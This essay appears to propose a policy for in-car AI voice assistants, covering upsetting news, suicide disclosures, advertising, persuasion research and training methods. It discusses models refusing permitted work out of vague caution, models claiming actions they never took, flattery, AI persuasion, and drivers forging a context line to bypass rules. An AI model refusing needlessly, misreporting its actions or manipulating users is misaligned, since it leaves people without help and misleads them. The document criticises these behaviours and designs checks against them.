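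Whether to postpone an upsetting topic depends partly on whether the driver already knows the news. A driver who asks about an HbA1c of 6.8 already has the number and is worrying about what it means. Postponing the answer would add suspense to that worry, so the assistant should give a short answer now and save the details for after the drive.

An unopened email from the lab is different, because the driver isn't yet worrying about its contents. The assistant shouldn't announce it during the drive. If the driver asks for new emails, the assistant can say, "There's one from the lab. Do you want it now or when you've parked?" It has to ask this about every medical result, because if it asked only about bad ones, drivers would soon learn that the question meant bad news.

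Urgency depends on what happens if the driver has to wait. A school's message that a child has broken an arm is upsetting, but the driver may need to change direction, so the assistant should pass it on briefly, say where the child is and offer directions: "Ella has hurt her arm and is at the school office. She's safe. Shall I take you there?" The assistant should say "she's safe" only if the school did.

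### A driver who mentions suicide

If a driver on the motorway says, "I don't want to be here any more," the assistant should respond at once because this is a safety matter, even though the subject is upsetting. Afroze and colleagues include emergencies among their seven responses, but a category doesn't specify what an assistant should say. The steps proposed below combine common suicide-prevention advice with the evidence on driving. Crisis-line staff should review and test any such script before a company releases it.

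1. **Stay with them and ask directly.** "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about suicide?" A plain question doesn't put the idea into someone's head, and it shows that the subject isn't off limits.
2. **Check for immediate danger.** "Do you feel you might act on that now?" If the answer is yes, or the driver may act on it while driving, the assistant should call the emergency services and tell the driver that it is doing so.
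3. **Help them stop safely.** "There's a service area in four minutes. Let's get you there. I'll stay with you." A motorway shoulder is a dangerous place to wait, so the assistant should suggest it only if the driver can't safely go any further.
4. **Connect them to a person.** In the United States, people can call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. The assistant should offer to place the call hands-free and stay until someone answers.

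Until a distressed driver has stopped the car, the assistant should keep its sentences short and calm. It should leave the reasons for the distress to a counsellor, because asking about them would upset the driver further at 100 km/h. If the driver goes quiet, the assistant need only say "I'm still here" occasionally. It shouldn't wait silently, as it usually would, because the driver may take silence for abandonment.

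Some suicidal drivers won't want to stop. Arguing with them or threatening to end the conversation would make things worse. The assistant can still offer to connect them by phone to a trained person while they drive. The call takes attention from the road, but a suicidal driver is already distracted, and a trained person can do more for them than an assistant can.

Many remarks will be figures of speech, such as "This traffic makes me want to die", and usually need no response. If the meaning is unclear, the assistant can ask one question ("Do you mean the drive, or is it more than that?"). This takes a few seconds and does little harm if the driver was joking.

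Some current apps couldn't follow all these steps. ChatGPT in CarPlay can't access the driver's live location or control other apps, so it couldn't find the service area or place the call by itself. But Apple lets chatbots show a call button, which a driver could tap after stopping. An assistant that can't show one should at least say the number aloud.

### Why an abrupt refusal is the worst reply

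If a driver mentions suicide and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that while you're driving," the driver would hear a rejection, possibly after working up the courage to tell anyone at all. They would still be driving, alone with the same thoughts, with no plan to stop and nobody to call.

In less serious cases, the same sentence still fails to keep the driver's attention on the road. A refusal doesn't stop the driver thinking about the blood test. It also doesn't tell them whether the assistant will ever answer, which gives them a reason to reach for the phone. No study has compared drivers' reactions to a refusal with their reactions to other responses, so this ranking is based on reasoning.

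Developers may still be tempted by refusals because a transcript with no risky content looks safe. Vague instructions to be careful can also lead a model to refuse. In one test by Afroze and colleagues, a small model given only general safety guidance refused every command it should have carried out.

### How to postpone

Postponing a request works only if the driver can stop thinking about it, which requires trusting the assistant to come back to it. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested postponed speech with 41 passengers in a simulated self-driving car. In one version, the car's assistant commented immediately on every event, such as stopping for a pedestrian. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a fixed plan based on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone.

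The passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less of an interruption, and they trusted it about as much as the other one. This suggests that people don't lose trust in an assistant because it holds something back. It doesn't show that postponing makes a driver safer, because the passengers weren't driving and the messages were about the ride. Hamid and colleagues also identify a useful test, which is whether the information will still be worth having later. An explanation of a blood test can wait for hours, but a comment on a junction is useless within seconds.

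For drivers, postponing could work like this:

- **Say so once, after giving something useful.** "That's in the diabetes range, but one test usually isn't enough for a diagnosis. I've saved the details for when you're parked." The assistant shouldn't repeat the last part after every follow-up question.
- **Save the thread.** The assistant should keep the question, what it has already said and what it left out, so that the driver doesn't have to start again or try to remember the question for the rest of the trip.
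- **Offer it again when parked.** A red light doesn't count. If the assistant can read the gear, it should wait until the car is in Park and the driver has had a few seconds to finish parking. If it can't, it can make the offer when the user next opens the app on the phone.

The offer should be discreet, because someone else may be in the car by then. "Do you want to go back to your earlier question?" is better than "Shall we talk about your diabetes?" If the driver ignores the offer, the assistant should leave the saved answer in the app and not bring it up again.

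Offering to answer "when you're parked" can sound ominous, and it may also be useless to a driver with three hours to go. The assistant could instead mention a rest area 20 minutes ahead.

### The case for letting drivers decide

A serious objection to these restrictions is that drivers are adults, and the law lets most of them talk hands-free about whatever they like. Passengers discuss divorce, debt and death with drivers every day, and nobody proposes to forbid it. Drivers can also see the road, which most assistants can't. If an assistant postpones or declines a request, the driver may look for the answer on a phone instead.

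This objection has some support from the crash data on hands-free calls and from the steadier driving that Bond and colleagues saw with a ChatGPT-based agent. According to The Open University's *Improving road safety*, a committee of British MPs recommended in 2019 that the government extend its phone ban to hands-free use, after hearing evidence from Gemma Briggs, who had led the spider study. The government instead backed more public education and a tighter law on hand-held phones.

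The fact that passengers may say anything to a driver isn't a strong reason to let an assistant do the same. Lansdown and Stephens found that driving was worst when couples argued in the car, so what passengers are allowed to say isn't always safe. Unlike an assistant, passengers also share the danger.

A second reply is that drivers can accept a greater chance of crashing for themselves, but not on behalf of a cyclist in the next lane who hasn't agreed to it. Drivers are also poor judges of their own distraction. Most of those in the Gemini Live test barely noticed theirs.

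Teaching people about distraction before they drive may respect their freedom more than restricting them on the road. The Open University offers an online activity that lets people experience how distracting a phone is. About half of respondents said they used a phone while driving, and 72 percent of those said they would now avoid it or limit their hands-free use. Respondents had chosen to take part, however, and may not have done what they intended. An assistant could offer a similar activity during setup, while the car is parked.

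The objection is a good reason not to ban topics. There is no good evidence that being unable to ask about diabetes makes an adult safer, and there is some reason to fear it makes them less safe. But the objection does not rule out limits on screens and on tasks that overload memory, because it is much clearer that these take attention away from driving, and the driver usually loses little by waiting.

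### When "go on anyway" should prevail

Drivers know best whether they want to hear a piece of news now, but the road study by Kim and colleagues showed that they know much less about how much attention it will take. If a driver says "go on anyway", the assistant should therefore discuss the subject, but not while the driver is in the middle of a junction.

| The driver insists on | Should the assistant go on? |
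|---|---|
| The full explanation of the blood test | Yes, in short parts |
| An upsetting email, read aloud | Yes |
| More of the interview rehearsal | Yes, on easy roads |
| Sending the furious message | Yes, after reading it back once |
| The contract, read aloud | Yes, but it should leave the signing until the car is parked |
| The arithmetic game | No |
| Video or a page of text on the screen | No |

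The message is the hardest request to decide. The driver may regret sending it but is entitled to do so, and reading it back takes only a few seconds. The arithmetic game is different because its purpose is to occupy the driver's attention, other road users share the risk, and the driver loses nothing of value by going without it. The assistant also shouldn't help a driver under 18 in California get around the state's ban on hands-free phone use.

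One clear instruction should be enough, because asking "Are you sure?" after every part of the explanation adds to the talking the assistant was supposed to limit. The permission should last until the end of the drive, but only for that subject. The assistant should still pause when the traffic gets difficult, then continue without asking for permission again.

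## Advertising, persuasion and purchases behind the wheel

The companies behind an assistant may want it to make a sale, sign the driver up for a subscription or suggest a stop at a restaurant that pays for visits. Suppose the assistant tells the driver with the blood test that 6.8 is in the diabetes range, then adds, "A home glucose monitor could help you keep track. I can order one for £39, and it'll arrive tomorrow."

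One worry about this offer is that it takes attention from the road. It lasts about eight seconds, or 200 metres at 100 km/h, and leaves the driver with a decision to think about. Another is that a driver watching a lorry merge may be too busy to notice that one test isn't a diagnosis and that no doctor has recommended a monitor. A shorter pitch would help with the first worry but not the second. The evidence that busy drivers miss such gaps in a pitch is weaker than many people would expect.

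### Whether distraction makes people easier to persuade

The idea that distraction can make people easier to persuade goes back to an experiment that Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby published in 1964. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) describes how college students heard a professor's speech attacking fraternities. Some watched the professor give the speech, while others heard it over an amusing short film about something else. The speech persuaded the second group more. Festinger and Maccoby proposed that people usually argue back in their heads, and that the film kept the students from doing so.

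If that is right, distraction should help weak arguments most, because they give people the most to object to. Petty, Wells and Brock tested this in 1976 by having students listen to a message while they noted where an X flashed on a screen. Distraction raised agreement when the arguments were weak and lowered it when they were strong. On this account, the seller with the weakest arguments gains most from reaching a driver in heavy traffic. But Stiff and Mongeau point out that the study didn't find the expected link between distraction and the thoughts people had about the message, which weakens the explanation.

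Later evidence mostly points the other way. Buller combined 38 studies in 1986 and found that distractions from outside the message generally made people harder to persuade, because they understood less of the message. The effect was moderate at best. Buller found little support for the arguing-back explanation, though the studies may not have measured people's counterarguments well enough to test it fairly.

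Driving is a distraction from outside the message, so Buller's result suggests that a busy driver should be slightly harder to persuade. That may hold for a detailed case for changing insurers, but it is less likely to hold for a short offer such as "£39, and it'll arrive tomorrow", which takes almost no effort to understand. Stiff and Mongeau note that small distractions are unlikely to reduce comprehension enough to matter.

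Interruptions may even help a seller. Stiff and Mongeau describe five studies from 2015 in which Kupor and Tormala interrupted persuasive messages, for example with a pause that looked like a video loading. The interruptions made people think more favourably of the message and made them more inclined to act on it. An assistant that pauses at junctions and resumes afterwards could therefore make a sales pitch more effective. The assistant should drop a promotion that traffic interrupts, even if the driver asked for it, and return to it only if the driver asks again.

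### Believing false claims while busy

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested the idea that people accept a statement as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. Participants saw statements labelled true or false and were sometimes interrupted by a tone that required a button press, much as in a detection response task. After an interruption, they were more likely to take a false statement for a true one.

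The best-known test is Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone's *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993). People acted as judges and read two crime reports with the false statements printed in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half of the readers also had to watch a stream of numbers for the digit 5. This half recommended an average of 11.15 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they made it look milder. For the other half, the averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years.

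*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) reports a different result, which weakens what would otherwise be a strong reason to protect drivers. Its first experiment was also closer to using a spoken assistant, because 74 students listened to the reports. One voice read the true statements and another read the false ones, and half of the students counted forms of the French verb *avoir* as they listened. The false statements swayed both groups about equally, with an effect size of 0.48 for the busy students and 0.57 for the rest, although counting made students worse at remembering which statements were true, false or new. A second experiment, in which 43 students read the reports, also found no significant difference in how much the false statements swayed busy and undistracted students.

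*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) replicated one of the 1990 experiments and found that people mistook false statements for true ones more often than true for false when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. A language model's mistakes usually sound plausible, so people's greater caution about implausible statements offers drivers little protection.

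People absorb false claims even when they have nothing else to do, and it is uncertain whether being busy makes this worse. This is a reason to make assistants accurate for everyone, but a poor basis for claiming that drivers are especially gullible.

None of these experiments involved driving, but a direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could play the same pitch, with either strong or weak arguments, to people driving a simulator and to people sitting in a parked one, then compare how many accept.

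### How persuasive language models are

The assistant's own ability to persuade is a better-documented reason for caution. The evidence was still mixed in December 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, although results varied widely between studies. With other factors held constant, conversations persuaded more than single messages, and health topics produced larger effects than politics.

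Much stronger evidence came six months later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

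| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and a similar delay, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims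 did.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people and 17 models, found that models persuade more when they give more information. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to argue with information both increased persuasion more than tailoring the message to the individual did. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate information. This suggests that a driving policy should focus less on whether the assistant knows the driver's tastes and more on how many claims it makes in a row.

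AI can also persuade people to give money. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The sums in the study were small, and a £39 order is a bigger decision, but the AI's effect was three times as large as the professionals'.

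### What carries over to speech in a car

Most of this research used text, but *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested speech. Most of its 616 UK participants talked aloud with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The conversations averaged about ten minutes. One version of the model had instructions to maintain that feminism has gone too far, another that it hasn't gone far enough, and a third had no assigned position. The researchers didn't tell any version to persuade participants.

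Both assigned positions moved people's opinions in the intended direction, and the pro-feminist one moved them further. The version with no assigned position also moved people towards feminism, so a developer can't rule out political influence just by not assigning a position. Nearly all the conversations contained flattery or excessive agreement. This affected how people experienced the conversation but wasn't linked to how much their opinions changed, so asking drivers whether they enjoyed a conversation wouldn't show whether it had influenced them.

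*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found that AI persuaded people in spoken conversations, but its audio group had only 24 people, and they could see a transcript, which a driver can't safely read.

Short answers would make an assistant less persuasive, but it could still persuade. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues limited to human-length replies wrote about 55 words per reply over an average of 6.4 exchanges. That is some 350 words, which an assistant could speak in under two and a half minutes. In text, those replies moved people by nearly ten points, and a voice assistant wouldn't have to wait a minute and a half between replies. Without that limit, the AI's side of the conversation would take nearly 13 minutes to speak, which still fits into many commutes.

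Different arguments persuade people when they listen than when they read. According to Stiff and Mongeau, people understand simple messages about equally well in any format, but they understand difficult ones best in writing. In one study, factual messages were more convincing in writing, while personal testimonials were more convincing as audio, probably because a voice conveys emotion. A driver may therefore lose track of 37 claims about glucose monitors but respond to one story about a grateful customer, which a limit on the number of claims would still allow.

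### Advertising, sponsored stops and voice purchases

NHTSA and Google both restrict advertising text on a car's screen, but those limits don't cover an advertisement that an assistant speaks.

When OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health, and that it would label them and place them separately below the answer. On those terms, the driver with the blood test shouldn't hear about a monitor. But a spoken answer has no space below it, so an ad has to come before, after or in the middle of what the driver wanted to hear, and the driver can't skip it by looking elsewhere. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

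A driver who accepts an advertiser's suggestion during navigation visits the business in person, which a chatbot used at home doesn't offer. Waze, Google's navigation app, has sold pins on its map and ads that appear once the car has been standing still for a few seconds. Waiting for the car to stop is better than showing an ad at 100 km/h, but someone at a red light is still driving.

Paid placement matters more in speech than on a map. A map can show ten cafés with "sponsored" beside the first, and the driver can still see the other nine. An assistant that keeps its answers short will name one or two. If one of those paid to be included, the driver may never hear about a closer one.

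Drivers could already buy things from the dashboard in 2017, when General Motors launched Marketplace, a service for ordering coffee or booking a restaurant table, even on the move. GM said the service complied with voluntary guidelines on driver distraction, but the head of the National Safety Council, a US charity, said nothing about it was safe. GM has since closed it, but Apple allows parking and fast-food apps in CarPlay. An assistant can remove most of the tapping from such purchases, so drivers look away from the road less, but they also no longer look at the price before buying.

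### Persuading drivers to be safer

A ban on all persuasion would also stop an assistant from urging a tired driver to rest. The system that Xiang and colleagues tested for Level 3 cars was an attempt at useful persuasion. The researchers first interviewed 20 drivers, who wanted brief, casual advice that gave no orders and didn't dwell on bad consequences. The system chose from six strategies, including pointing out a risk, offering encouragement and appealing to a shared interest in safety. The fixed warnings it was compared with stated plain facts, such as "Raining outside".

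Persuasion reduced secondary tasks on the three easier stretches of road but had the opposite effect on the most dangerous one. On the easiest stretch, drivers averaged 4.5 tasks in five minutes with persuasion, compared with 6.3 with the fixed warnings. Drivers cut back sharply as the road got more dangerous when they were given plain facts, but much less when the system used friendly persuasion. The reassuring tone may have made the danger seem smaller, or drivers may have relied on the system to tell them when to worry, but the study can't show which.

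One small simulator study can't settle how a safety message should sound, but this one suggests that it is sensible to give gentle advice when the driver has time to consider it and a short, plain warning otherwise.

### Five rules, and the driver who asks for an argument

The five rules below are proposals. Each is specific enough for a tester to mark an answer as a pass or a fail.

| Rule | Passes | Fails |
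|---|---|---|
| Don't promote anything the driver hasn't asked about | "That's in the diabetes range. Your doctor should repeat the test." | The same answer, plus an offer to order a monitor |
| Disclose payment in the same sentence | "There's a sponsored café in four minutes, or a closer one in two." | "There's a café in four minutes", with a label on the screen |
| Don't take sides on contested political questions | "The toll is £5." | "The toll is £5, and it's a fair way to cut traffic." |
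| Confirm small purchases for the trip and hold others until parked | "Parking is £2 an hour. Shall I pay?" | Ordering the monitor after a distracted "yeah, fine" |
| Allow honest safety advice | "You've been driving for three hours. There's a rest area in ten minutes." | Inventing a crash statistic to make the driver stop |

The obvious objection is that a driver who asks for an argument should get one. Adults listen to political radio and advertisements in their cars every day, and an assistant that won't make a case on request is less useful and rather condescending. This objection affects the five rules very differently.

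If the driver says, "Convince me to buy a glucose monitor," the assistant can argue for one, because the rule against promotion covers only what the driver didn't ask for. It should still mention the best reason not to buy one, in this case that the diagnosis isn't certain. Defining promotion is harder. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026), an audit of five models, found persuasive techniques in virtually all everyday conversations, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. Every assistant would fail a test that counted all of these. A tester should instead check whether the answer recommends a product, service or subscription that the driver neither asked about nor needs for the task.

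The objection is no reason to leave paid results unlabeled, since someone who wants an argument can judge it better if they know who paid for it. The assistant can disclose this with one word, "sponsored", which should come before the name because a driver dealing with traffic may miss the end of the sentence.

The political rule is the one that needs an exception. A driver who asks for the best case for a road toll is making a reasonable request, and refusing it would treat an ordinary subject as forbidden. The assistant should give the argument in two or three points, say whose argument it is and offer the other side. It should leave a longer debate until after the drive or, if the driver insists, keep it to short parts on easy roads. In the simulator study by Dula and colleagues, people drove more dangerously when a caller argued against their deeply held beliefs, so asking the assistant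 to argue with the driver about immigration is riskier than asking what supporters say.

The rule should still apply when nobody has asked for an opinion. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, the model with no assigned position still changed people's views, so testers can't rely on checking an assistant's instructions. They could ask it for the case for a toll and the case against it, then compare the number of claims, the strength of the wording and the caveats in each.

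A driver who asks for an argument for buying something hasn't agreed to buy it. Parking, charging and a coffee on the route cost little, and they are useless if they come too late, so one confirmation that includes the price is enough. The driver could set a spending limit while parked. The assistant should save anything else, including the monitor, in a basket for later.

Some evidence suggests that waiting helps, though over a much longer period than a drive. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable after about four and a half months. An order placed under the AI's influence can still stand after that influence fades. Nobody has tested whether an hour's delay makes a difference, but a driver who still wants the monitor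 after parking has lost very little by waiting.

Drivers may want less persuasion when the assistant gives safety advice. The assistant should give its reason once and accept a no unless something changes, such as the car starting to drift out of its lane. It shouldn't exaggerate, since a driver who catches it inventing a danger may ignore the next real one. It should also refuse to help a driver ignore danger. If a driver who has nearly fallen asleep says, "Tell me I'm fine to do another hour," the assistant should decline and give the distance to the next place to stop.

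## Training an assistant to change its behaviour for drivers

A written driving policy changes nothing until someone gets a model to follow it. Developers have five ways to do this, from cheapest to deepest:

1. a system prompt that contains the policy
2. a context field, a short line that tells the model on each turn whether the user is driving
3. code that checks or blocks the model's actions
4. fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example answers
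5. reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and learns from scores against written criteria

Prompts, context fields and code work with almost any model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a team needs either access to the weights or a training service from the model's developer. Most teams should probably start with a prompt, a context field and some code, and train the model only to fix the problems that remain.

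### Prompts and context fields

The rules for answers fit in a short system prompt, such as this invented one:

> If the context line shows that the user is driving, put the answer first and stay under 50 words, unless they ask for something long. End with a question only if you need the answer. Don't comment on their driving unless it affects their safety. If they're parked, answer as usual.

A developer can write this prompt in an afternoon and correct it the next day, but it has to overcome habits from training, such as asking another question. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, encouraged follow-up questions in live conversations, including offers of more detail (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a birdwatcher tries to identify small yellow birds. OpenAI approved a reply that also asked where the user had seen them. It marked a plain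 factual reply as a violation for responding "transactionally", though a driver would be better off with that reply.

A model's behaviour can also change after the app maker writes the prompt. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise in October for people on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. A prompt for "half the usual length" would give those groups answers of different lengths, so a word limit is safer.

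The system prompt stays the same while the driver stops, parks and sets off again, so the app tracks these changes in a context field. Each time the user speaks, it adds a line such as "driving: likely; demand: high; automation: off". The line should go at the end of the model's input. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) put the fixed instructions first and the changing details last in the input for an in-car assistant, which let the provider reuse earlier processing for 78 percent of the input.

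Developers can refresh the instructions, as well as the facts, on every turn. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave an in-car assistant a library of short instruction files, each for one kind of job, such as operating the lights. On every turn, the model reads a one-line description of each file, loads the relevant files and drops the rest. The model could then load a file on handling bad news when the subject comes up, instead of relying on a prompt from 20 turns ago.

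Another model wrote the instruction files by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same jobs. The researchers then tested the assistant on 30 new tasks from CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants. With the same underlying model, the share of tasks it got right on all three tries rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the typical task took 26 seconds instead of 21. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better instructions and how much from repeating them.

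A context field fails when it is wrong, out of date or forged. Only the app should be able to write it, or a driver could get round the policy by saying "driving: no". Updates are harder to time in newer voice systems, because these have no clear turns. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* describes a move from separate turns to a continuous stream of speech. With such a system, the app should send an updated field whenever the driving changes. If the car brakes hard, the app itself should mute the speech rather than wait for the model to react.

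### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers can rely on a prompt only if the model follows their instructions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their apps within those limits, and users direct the model within the developer's limits. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. A developer can therefore tell the assistant to give drivers shorter answers or keep pictures off the screen.

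OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026 added a section on context. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes several principles that would apply to a driver:

- The model shouldn't mention context just because it has it, so it needn't begin every answer with "Since you're driving".
- A request in one situation isn't a lasting preference. A driver who says "go on anyway" about a blood test hasn't asked for long answers about everything.
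- A preference that the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction from the same level or a higher one. If the model has noticed that a user likes detail, the app maker's 50-word limit still applies.
- Information that suits a private answer may not belong in a message to someone else. A text telling Sam that the driver is late shouldn't mention the lab.

If the context field shows 100 km/h and the user says "I'm parked", the driving policy has to specify which one the model should act on, because the rule on inferred preferences doesn't resolve conflicts about facts.

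The revised Spec also covers a case much like the driver's furious message to an employer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on a user who might later regret an angry email. Under that passage, the model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. This is consistent with the assistant offering once to keep the message as a draft, then sending it if the driver insists.

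OpenAI's guidance on voice has become less specific. An edition from early 2025 covered spoken conversation in its chapter on style, but the October revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance. Cornelißen writes that style should now depend more on users' preferences. That leaves the length of a spoken answer largely to app makers and users.

Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude, its constitution, emphasises character more than rules, as Mowshowitz notes. Claude should treat instructions from "operators", the companies that build products on it, much as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer, and follow even unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate reason. A word limit for drivers clearly has one. But operators can't stop Claude from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, so a driver who mentions suicide should get help even from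 an app whose prompt allows only music and navigation.

Neither document seems to have a rule for users who are driving, and Constantin and Cornelißen don't mention one in the revised Spec. Such a rule wouldn't be enough by itself, since OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Code that checks each action

In several designs from 2026, the model only proposes an action, and ordinary code decides whether it goes ahead. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, give an example with a policy that the car must close any window more than 20 percent open when the air conditioning comes on:

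1. A language model translates the written policy into rules that code can run. It does this once for each policy.
2. The driver asks for air conditioning, and the assistant's model proposes switching it on. Nothing happens yet.
3. The code looks up the windows. The driver's is 25 percent open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear ones are 0 and 10 percent open.
4. The code returns the proposal with the two missing commands, to close the driver's window and the front passenger's.
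5. The model adds them, and the code checks the new proposal before releasing it.

Another of their checks blocks any action that needs permission until the model has asked and the driver has agreed. A third compares the model's claims with its actions, so "I have closed all windows" is sent back for correction if the model never closed them. That check would be useful for postponed topics, because an assistant can easily tell a driver "I've saved the details for when you're parked" without having saved anything.

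Matveev built the rules into the tools, so the model can't open a window without triggering the relevant check. When an action needs the driver's approval, the code stores the exact action and carries it out once the driver agrees. For messages, this would mean that Sam gets the text the driver heard, not a new version with a different arrival time. The code also adds mandatory information, such as a toll road warning, if the model has left it out. An app could add the word "sponsored" in the same way.

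The table shows how often each assistant completed a task correctly on all three tries in the same kind of 30-task test, compared with the organisers' basic assistant.

| Design | Model | Correct on all three tries | Basic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matveev: rules built into tools | gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 13.3%, same model |
| Bouchekir and colleagues: code checks each proposal | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 50.0%, probably a different model |
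| Wu and colleagues: instructions chosen each turn | GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.0% | 50.0%, same model |

Each of the 30 tasks is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Bouchekir and colleagues' assistant beat the basic one by a single task. Their comparison figures also match those Wu and colleagues report for GPT-5.6-Sol, so some of the difference may come from the model.

Matveev's gain is much larger, but it comes from an entirely new system, which also lets the model run several steps at once. The runner-up is a better comparison for judging consistency, because both assistants succeeded in 57 of 90 individual attempts. Matveev's assistant got 60 percent of the tasks right on all three tries, while the runner-up got only 50 percent. Matveev attributes the difference to code that applies the same rule every time. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the same system solved more tasks at least once but was less consistent,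 and again scored 60 percent.

Better instructions without policy code got the highest score in the table, so these results don't prove that code is the better choice. Combining the two might do better.

Checking can also be slow. The design by Bouchekir and colleagues took 19.2 seconds per turn, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel more than 500 metres. The basic assistant took 3.2 seconds. Matveev's system finished a typical task in about three seconds, on hardware built for speed. It makes sense for a driving assistant to check only actions that matter, such as sending a message or making a payment, and to give ordinary answers without checking them.

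### Which rules code can enforce

Matveev's test for putting a rule in code is whether the rule's outcome follows automatically from known facts. The table applies this test to rules from the driving policy proposed in earlier sections.

| Rule | Can code enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a message before sending it | Yes | The app can block sending until the driver says yes |
| No video while the car is moving | Yes, if the app can read the gear | The car is either in Park or it isn't |
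| Say "sponsored" before a paid result | Yes, if the search data include payments | The code can add the word |
| Keep answers under 50 words | Partly | Code can count words but can't choose which to cut |
| Ask when a request is ambiguous | No | It depends on what the driver meant |
| Save the details of an upsetting topic for later | No | It depends on the topic and the person |

Code is poorly suited to editing what the assistant says, for example to enforce a word limit. If the app cuts the speech after 50 words, it may remove a warning at the end. It could send the answer back to the model to be shortened, but the driver would have to wait. Some voice systems may also speak the answer before it can be shortened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes one model that both listens and speaks, and passes harder reasoning to a back end. Code can still check an action there,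 but it probably has little chance to inspect a sentence before the driver hears it.

Upsetting topics are harder to detect. A list of words such as "cancer" and "divorce" would flag a question about the Tropic of Cancer and miss "The school rang again". A second language model could classify topics more sensibly, but that would replace one model's judgement with another's.

Bouchekir and colleagues ran into the same limit. Their assistant got 70 percent of tasks right on all three tries when it had to recognise that something was unavailable, but only 40 percent when the request was ambiguous. Code could check whether the assistant had asked a question, but not whether it should have. All three designs dealt mainly with tasks such as controlling the car and planning routes, so their scores don't show how well an assistant would shorten an explanation or handle bad news.

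### A matched pair of training examples

Fine-tuning can teach a model some of the judgement that code can't supply. The simplest method adjusts the model's weights to make good answers to a set of example requests more likely. Another method uses a good and a bad answer to each request, and adjusts the weights to make the good one more likely relative to the bad one.

The most useful training example for a driving policy is a pair in which a parked user and a driver make the same request. For instance, both might be flying from Manchester and ask, "My flight tomorrow has been cancelled. What am I entitled to?"

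| Context | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | "The airline has to offer you a refund or another flight. Don't take the refund if you still want to go, because then it doesn't have to rebook you." | "I can't help with travel claims while you're driving. Please focus on the road." |
| Parked | "The airline has to let you choose between a full refund and another flight to the same place. If you still want to go, pick the flight, because taking the refund usually ends its duty to rebook you. While you wait, it has to provide meals, and a hotel if you're stuck overnight. You may also be due compensation of up to £520, unless the cause was outside the airline's control. Keep your receipts, and I can help you write the claim." | The short answer that was good for the driver |

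The same short answer is good in one row and bad in the other, so the model can't do well by learning that short answers are good. It has to use the context. The driver's version keeps the warning about the refund because the airline may text the driver to ask for a choice before they arrive, while the information about compensation can wait.

The training examples have to include difficult cases. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is hard. A driver who asks whether to accept a refund, with two minutes left to decide and a roundabout ahead, is a much better example than a driver who asks for a film, which is an easy case.

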